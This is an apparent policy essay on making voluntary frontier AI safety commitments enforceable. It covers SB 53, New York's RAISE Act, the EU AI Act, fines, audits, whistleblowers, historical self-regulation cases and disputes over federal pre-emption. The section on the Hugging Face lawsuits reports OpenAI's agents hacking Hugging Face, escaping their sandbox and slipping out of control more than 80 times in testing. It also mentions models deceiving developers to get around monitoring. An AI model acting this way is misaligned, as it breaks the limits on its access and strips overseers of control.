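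OpenAI, like Anthropic, has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company meets the EU's Code of Practice, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. A decent argument for this arrangement is that companies would make fewer ambitious promises if every one became legally enforceable. But readers should then treat the voluntary document as a plan that the company may change, not a legal guarantee.

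### Why commitments fail

Competition is the best-documented reason for weakening promises to pause. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

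But a pause is expensive even for a company with no rivals, so either competition or expense could explain these facts. A better test is whether a company supports a limit that would apply to everyone. If it fears only falling behind, it should welcome one, but if it mainly wants to avoid the expense, it should still object. Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed such limits, while Meta opposes reviews before release no matter who carries them out. This makes competition a more convincing explanation for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Meta, but it is weak evidence because a company gives up very little by supporting a limit that may never be adopted.

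Neglect seems the more likely reason that companies failed to keep easy promises, since they lost little by doing nothing. Neither competition nor cost explains these failures. Publishing a safety framework need not delay a model, and a large company can easily afford to reward people who find flaws.

Immature methods partly explain OpenAI's case, because a good test of long-range autonomy would have settled whether its narrower rule applied. They do not explain xAI's case, because xAI had a test, a limit and a clear result. The uncertainty in these cases also always ended in a release, which is suspicious. However, a watchdog that looks for violations will not list the times when a company was too cautious. OpenAI was cautious when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, and that decision drew attention only because of what OpenAI did next.

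Judging by their public statements, the companies that weakened their promises had not come to think AI was less dangerous. The Index notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that other leading companies and countries stopped too. Anthropic says it instead changed its view of whether pausing alone would make anyone safer. That view is a judgement about competitors, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic changed its mind because of the evidence or because of commercial pressure. They could judge better if companies stated, when making a promise, what evidence would lead them to withdraw it.

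## What can make a provisional guideline enforceable?

A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment can still end up in court. A government may sue it for deception if it falsely told the public that it followed a guideline. Customers can write a guideline into a contract. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless may also consider what careful developers normally do. Some US states have passed laws that penalise large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks.

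Most of these routes can be used only after someone has been misled or harmed, and the fines in the new state laws are too small to make a rich company keep an expensive promise. Court orders, audits and employees who can safely report problems probably matter more.

### Misleading the public

Deception law applies to AI companies without new legislation. The Federal Trade Commission can act when a company's statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

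State attorneys general can often seek fines for a first deception. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI in a lawsuit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land (2026). These fines can add up because a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

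Deception laws work best on precise promises. If a developer says it monitors every test, a few unmonitored tests could make the statement false, but if it says only that it takes safety seriously, a court will probably treat that as advertising talk no reasonable person relies on. These laws are also little use against a company that openly rewrites a promise before breaking it. Even xAI's release of a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty would be a difficult case, because xAI published the result and a customer who read it would have known the truth.

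### Investors, customers and governments

Securities law protects people who buy and sell a company's shares. Investors who sue for fraud can recover damages, but they generally have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made an important false statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek fines, and for some charges it needs to prove only negligence. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the agency's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after a fatal crash.

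A company that lists its shares faces more of this risk, because people who buy in the offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving intent. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was expected to file for a public offering within weeks. But securities law covers investors' losses, so a dangerous test that never affects the share price gives shareholders little basis to sue.

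A contract can make a guideline binding even if the developer has deceived no one. A hospital that buys an AI system could require the developer to complete certain tests before each update. If the developer skips them, the hospital can end the contract or sue for its losses, and it has to prove only that the contract required the tests and that the developer did not complete them. Most customers are too small to negotiate such terms, and people outside the contract usually cannot enforce them.

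Governments have more bargaining power. A federal agency could buy only from developers that follow a named standard. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lied about compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee can sue over the lie on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies, and the former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million.

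Regulators can also require a company to sign a contract in exchange for an approval. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, when it restructured in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta could obtain this agreement only because OpenAI needed his consent to restructure.

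### Negligence and industry custom

A person injured by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. The usual remedy is damages. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, so negligence is a better route for a patient who received dangerous advice than for a business that lost sales during an outage.

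Voluntary guidelines can become enforceable because courts consider industry custom when deciding what reasonable care requires. Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, so a developer that runs no dangerous-capability tests would struggle to explain why. It could not avoid liability just by showing that it never signed a commitment.

A court can hold a company liable even if it followed industry custom. In 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing barges up the US east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather warnings that led others to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. An AI developer that left its agents unmonitored during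 hacking tests could be held liable for the same reason, even if its competitors also did so.

Hand later put the idea into a formula. A precaution is reasonable if its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. Suppose monitoring a test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $200 million loss from 2% to 1%. Monitoring reduces the expected loss by $2 million, so leaving it out would be careless. The formula is hard to apply to frontier AI because nobody knows *P* with much confidence, and experts for the two sides could give a jury very different figures.

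Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

### Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If the developer does not follow its framework, the attorney general can sue for a fine without showing that anyone was misled or hurt. This is much simpler than a negligence case because the attorney general has to show only what the framework required and what the company did.

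New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same basic approach. The table compares these two laws with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
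| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | No special scheme; the state's general labour law applies | EU whistleblower rules apply |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
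| Who can seek or impose it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The US laws share a weakness in that the developer writes most of the rule. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" capability thresholds and safeguards, but does not set the thresholds. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

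California's legislators also softened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the law does not create liability for what customers do with a model.

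The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can fine developers, demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers began in August 2026, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone in the first four months. This is weak evidence about its willingness to impose fines, because it must first investigate, send the company its findings and let the company reply.

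US transparency laws also face a constitutional challenge. xAI has sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj explains that xAI considers the law compelled speech and a forced disclosure of trade secrets, although OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. A district court refused to suspend the law during the case, and xAI appealed, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), a nonprofit defending the law, says the appeal will directly affect the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. If xAI wins on broad grounds, states may find it harder to require developers to publish safety frameworks.

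### When does a fine deter?

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if breaking it costs more than it gains. Let *F* be the fine, *p* the probability that the company has to pay it, and *G* the gain from breaking the rule. The fine deters only if

*pF* > *G*.

RAISE's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest that the law covers, earns

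$500 million / 365 ≈ $1.37 million a day.

Even if such a developer were certain to pay the full fine, it would lose less than one day's revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the fine equals about 53 minutes of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue grows with the company and always equals about 11 days' revenue (0.03 × 365).

Suppose the $10 billion developer has promised to finish a set of safety tests before launch, and the tests would delay the launch by two weeks. During the delay it would lose profits equal to 20% of its usual revenue, or

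14 × $27.4 million × 0.2 ≈ $77 million.

A $1 million fine would not deter this breach even if detection were certain. For the fines to deter it, California's attorney general would have to prove at least 77 separate violations, and SB 53 does not specify how to count them. The EU's maximum fine for this company would be about $300 million, which would deter the breach if the chance of paying it were above 26%.

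Some lawyers see California's fine differently. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) calls $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage companies to comply and keep records. This is plausible for the cheaper duties, such as publishing a framework. That might cost a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time, and anyone can see when a company has not done it, so *p* is close to one. The fine can therefore deter the kind of neglect that left several companies without the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but it is much too small to deter a company from breaking a rule that would delay a profitable launch.

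The calculation leaves out other costs that may be larger than the fine. If the state proves that a developer broke its own safety rules, the developer may lose customers and staff, and people it harmed can use the finding in their own lawsuits. A court order can be even more expensive. If the $10 billion developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a judge will delay its launch by 90 days, its expected loss is about $49 million, nearly 50 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

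A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability adds little deterrent against risks that could destroy far more than the company is worth. Managers may also expect to leave before a lawsuit ends. For the worst dangers, a rule that stops the activity in advance is much more useful than a fine or damages afterwards.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers serious interference with rights shared by the whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI also told his office that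 it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he is also seeking fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

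SB 53's reporting rule fits this case badly. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the rule covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. But the state would then have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

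The published framework could be more useful in court than the reporting rule. A plaintiff could present the framework as a public statement of how the company controls its models, then use alerts, messages and test records to show that the company did something else. A plaintiff who proved a breach of SB 53 could also argue that the breach is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge could then order the company to follow its framework, which SB 53's fine does not do.

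LASST has already used this method with another law. On 29 September it sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company broke California's law against computer hacking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST is seeking no damages, only a court order forbidding unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and LASST argues that it qualifies because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief people about the attack. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

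A private group that tried this with SB 53 would face another objection, because California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the attorney general to sue for the law's fines. The group could reply that it wants an order rather than a fine, an argument California courts have sometimes accepted for other laws. OpenAI could answer that legislators left enforcement to the attorney general so that competitors and campaigners could not use the law against developers. Both positions are reasonable, and no court has settled the question for SB 53.

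A court order could turn OpenAI's voluntary fixes into legal duties. For example, a judge could require the company to keep its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, and punish it for contempt if it dropped the rule. In September, Florida's attorney general requested a broader, temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. But judges are not experts in AI testing, and an order written around the failures of July 2026 may be a poor fit for the models of 2028.

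### What an independent auditor can check

An attorney general cannot sue over a breach that nobody discovers. Independent audits make discovery more likely by having an outside party check whether a developer did what a rule or its own policy requires. Auditors can establish whether a company finished its tests before launch, released the version it tested, and answered alerts on time. They need access to version histories, logs and staff, because a published framework contains almost none of this information.

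Like an ISO certificate, a clean compliance audit does not show that a model is safe. Auditors should therefore report separately on whether the company followed its procedure and whether the procedure could have detected the danger. The second judgement requires technical evaluators and is much less certain.

Auditors should also read every severe alert and sample only the routine ones, because a random sample can miss a rare but serious mistake. If staff mishandled 5% of alerts, a random sample of 60 has a 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95% chance of including at least one mistake. But if they mishandled a single alert out of 1,000, the same sample has only a 6% chance of including it.

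The auditor also needs to be free to report bad news. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. Auditors hired this way often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

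Pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so the effect might be smaller for AI audits. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. But AI developers could copy the whole arrangement. They could pay into a common fund, and a regulator or another independent body could assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work. Rules could also require auditors to rotate between companies and refuse consulting work from the developers they audit. American law already imposes some requirements of this kind on financial auditors.

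There may not be enough qualified auditors yet. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill became law. Illinois has chosen 2028 as its start date, and the companies in the Joint Commitment promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Early audits will probably be uneven in quality, but waiting until 2030 would give auditors less chance to learn the work.

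### Employees who report problems

Employees often know about a breach long before an auditor does. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used the channel and remind relevant staff of their rights every year, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, which protects the employee but means the public may never learn of the problem.

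The protection covers employees whose work involves critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer on another team who happens to find a problem, or a contractor hired to attack a model before release, who could be the first to see that its safeguards do not work. Other laws may protect some of these people. In May 2026, Connecticut passed its own protections for people who raise concerns about frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

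Protected reports raise the chance of a fine, *p*, but cannot make up for a small fine, *F*. If reports raise the chance of a $1 million fine from 10% to 50%, the expected fine rises from $100,000 to $500,000, still far below the $77 million the developer in the earlier example gains by launching early. Reports matter more when they lead to a court order or reach the board before the launch.

### Would companies promise less?

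Companies may respond to enforceable promises by making weaker ones. A developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to replace "we will stop training" with "we will consider appropriate measures". Anthropic's decision to write a separate, less demanding framework for SB 53 is consistent with this. Companies may also become less candid. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies to freeze development of the most advanced models, and that their complaint quotes the executives' warnings about catastrophic harm. Company lawyers who read it will probably advise executives to say less.

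Enforcement does give companies a reason to make weaker promises, but they also weaken promises that nobody can enforce. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. A weaker promise that a company has to keep may also protect the public better than a strict one it can abandon just before a launch.

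The objection is most damaging to a law like SB 53, which lets the company decide how much to promise. Legislators could fix this by setting a minimum, such as tests for named dangers, live monitoring of risky experiments and a deadline for reporting escapes. A company could not lower that minimum by rewriting its framework. For promises that go further, the law could require only that the company report honestly whether it kept them and give 60 days' notice before weakening them. Companies would then have less reason to avoid ambitious promises, although these promises would also bind them less.

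## Do interim guidelines lead to regulation or replace it?

Whether legislators ever set minimum duties may depend on the voluntary guidelines that come first. Lawmakers can learn from guidelines what works, or conclude from them that they need not act. Both have happened with earlier technologies. Governments adopted binding rules most readily where a public agency already had power over the industry, and no US federal agency yet has general power over how companies develop frontier models.

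### The two arguments

The stepping-stone argument holds that guidelines lead to regulation. It has three premises:

1. Legislators do not know in advance which safety practices work.
2. Developers that follow guidelines find out, and outsiders can learn from their experience.
3. Once most developers follow a practice, a law requiring it costs them little, and careful companies want it to bind their rivals too.

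If all three are true, guidelines make a law both better and easier to pass.

The substitute argument holds that guidelines replace regulation, for these reasons:

1. Legislatures have little time, and take up a new danger mainly when the public demands it.
2. A published guideline suggests that someone is already dealing with the danger, so the demand weakens.
3. Companies that write the guideline decide which dangers it covers, and legislators who do act start from the companies' text.

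If these are true, the law comes late or never, and requires little that companies were not already doing.

A law that copies an interim guideline supports the view that guidelines are a stepping stone to regulation only if the copied practice reduces harm, and the view that they replace regulation only if a stronger law would otherwise have passed. History provides some evidence about whether a practice reduced harm, but much less about whether a stronger law would have passed.

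### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched containment to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed research guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

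The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were not law, but the agency paid for much of the research and could withdraw its money. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after he used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines.

Nobody has traced an outbreak to this research, perhaps because the danger was smaller than biologists had feared. NIH scientists tested this and reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. By then the NIH had begun to relax its rules.

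Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, and from 1978 British law required researchers to notify the authorities. But at the US federal level, the guidelines took the place of a research statute, and the NIH was still revising them in 2024. Other agencies regulate the resulting drugs and crops, mostly under older laws.

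This may have been a good outcome. A statute passed in 1977 might have kept the original precautions in place for years, whereas the NIH could relax them as evidence came in. Critics objected that the NIH was also promoting the research it oversaw, but unlike a company that writes its own safety framework, the NIH had no product to launch and controlled the grants of the researchers it oversaw.

### Nuclear power

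After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant about every two years and grades the results. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and insurers consider the grades when they set premiums.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies on pressure from other utilities, and it works beside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine a plant or shut it down. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this had little effect until the NRC used its legal powers. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner's top executives left within about a year.

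A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so these figures cannot show how much INPO contributed.

One of INPO's practices led to a binding rule, but only after a lawsuit. The NRC had relied on INPO to accredit the utilities' training programmes instead of writing its own requirements. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had told the NRC to issue mandatory rules. The NRC issued one in 1993, and utilities could largely meet it with the programmes INPO had already accredited. This episode fits both arguments, because INPO had developed a practice good enough to codify, but the regulator left it voluntary until a court intervened.

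### Chemicals

In December 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main US chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution, accidents and transport. During the programme's first decade the association did not require outside audits, and it is not known to have expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

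Researchers could test Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, because US law requires plants to report how much toxic material they release. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their type of business were also more likely to join.

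Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. They estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing

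ln(1.159) / −ln(0.96) ≈ 3.6 years

of ordinary progress.

But in a companion study the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. A voluntary programme may therefore work fairly well where the company itself bears the losses from a failure. By the same reasoning, an AI developer has a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing its model's weights, but a weaker one to stop a customer from using the model to attack someone else.

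The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. Congress had separately ordered binding rules on preventing accidents in 1990, a year after an explosion at a Texas plant killed 23 workers. Responsible Care had not reduced pressure for regulation enough to prevent that law.

### Automated driving

US regulators at first asked little of companies developing automated vehicles. In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited them to publish voluntary safety self-assessments on 12 subjects, such as cybersecurity and what a vehicle does when its software fails. The assessments did not need NHTSA's approval, and a company that published none faced no penalty.

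By late 2019 only 16 developers had published a safety assessment, although more than 60 had permits to test vehicles in California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which was investigating the fatal Uber crash of 2018, urged NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory. In June 2021 NHTSA instead ordered companies to report crashes, some within a day, and could fine them about $23,000 per violation per day. It used powers Congress had given it long before, so it did not have to wait for a new law.

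The reports for roughly the first ten months covered 130 crashes involving automated driving systems and 392 involving driver-assistance systems. These counts do not show which company's vehicles were safest, because NHTSA did not collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates and some vehicles record crashes more completely than others. But the agency could now enforce a specific reporting duty. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

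The voluntary assessments never became binding. They may have been useful mainly for showing how little a regulator learns when companies describe their own precautions. Codifying the reporting duties did not make them permanent, since NHTSA relaxed some of them in 2025.

### What the state AI laws show

CSIS found that modest state AI bills mirroring industry practice became law while stronger ones failed, which is the closest thing to a test of these arguments on AI. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluations and forbade developers from deploying models that posed too much risk. Legislators removed both provisions, along with the bill's whistleblower protections. After California passed the final, less controversial version of SB 53, RAISE and a Massachusetts bill quickly became more similar to it, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect".

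Supporters of the stepping-stone argument can point out that companies published safety frameworks first and three states then required them by law. The laws also apply to developers that never adopted a framework voluntarily. The requirements can still become stricter, as Illinois showed by keeping the compulsory audits that California and New York had dropped.

Those who argue that interim guidelines replace regulation can point out that legislators removed the duties that could have delayed a release and kept mostly ones that leading companies had already accepted. CSIS itself describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator. It gives the example of Mythos, which no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict and which another company might have released.

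The best evidence on whether guidelines replace regulation would be why each strong provision failed. If legislators thought companies' promises made a provision unnecessary, the case that guidelines replace regulation would be much stronger. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason when he vetoed California's S.B. 1047 in 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and might give the public false confidence while smaller models became just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, which informed later proposals. CSIS attributes the failure of the strongest provisions largely to industry opposition, which companies could have mounted without any voluntary guidelines. The state bills are therefore good evidence that companies influence legislation, but only weak evidence that they do so through their guidelines.

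Some people who do voluntary safety work want it written into law. In September 2026, more than 200 academics, evaluators and others signed a letter about the conditions for credible outside evaluation. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, reports that they want those conditions to be increasingly "standardised, codified and enforced". The signatories have practical experience to offer, as the stepping-stone argument predicts, although such a law would also bring some of them work.

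### The dispute over a federal law

Much of the dispute in Congress is over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies would then face one set of rules instead of fifty, but states could no longer set stricter ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). CSIS notes that the draft's frontier rules had the same core as the state laws.

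In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

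OpenAI wants to reach a national standard through the states. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposes "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until these form a national baseline that Congress can then codify. He also asks for mandatory federal rules and concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" today.

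This is almost exactly the stepping-stone argument, but OpenAI's record weakens it. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, whereas Lehane lists it among the laws OpenAI has supported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also helps fund a political spending group that wants to pre-empt state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. These positions are compatible if the national standard is strict, but pre-emption by a weak standard would undo what the states had achieved.

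OpenAI's federal plan, outlined in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. If companies submitted ten models and CAISI had enough staff to finish only four evaluations on time, six could be released without a completed evaluation. The plan also relies on the phrase "severe risk" without defining it.

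Anthropic's public position on pre-emption sounds stricter. Pielemeier and colleagues found that the company opposes pre-emption unless the federal law at least matches the standards in Anthropic's own proposal. But on 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

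Critics called Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so companies could choose the least demanding one. A court deciding whether to issue a blocking order would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Like the original FRONTIER Act, the draft would have pre-empted the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

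The casualty and damage thresholds in Anthropic's draft resemble those in SB 53. California uses them mainly to define the catastrophic risks a developer must plan for, whereas the draft would have used them to limit what the government could stop. A high threshold is much more harmful in the second role, because the government could not act against a model likely to kill 40 people. A definition from a modest law can thus make a later law weaker than its supporters expected.

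Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a draft bill need not be the company's ideal, but still considers this one a bad starting point for negotiations. Cimino admitted that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The leak lets outsiders compare Anthropic's public position with what it gave legislators, which they can rarely do for other companies.

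The White House mostly opposes binding rules. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations…* (2026). A December 2025 order had already set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump's adviser David Sacks argues that existing rules hold companies responsible for harmful tools, as White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. This opposition began long before the White House accord, so the accord cannot have caused it, but officials can now offer the accord as an alternative to a law.

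The accord provides a rough test of whether voluntary promises relieve pressure on Congress. In mid-September, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill that might have required government approval for some models. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September. Companies signed the accord later that day, so the signing cannot explain the stall, though senators may have known the accord was coming.

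Within ten weeks, members of Congress had proposed stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that were under discussion in early December:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Government power |
|---|---|---|
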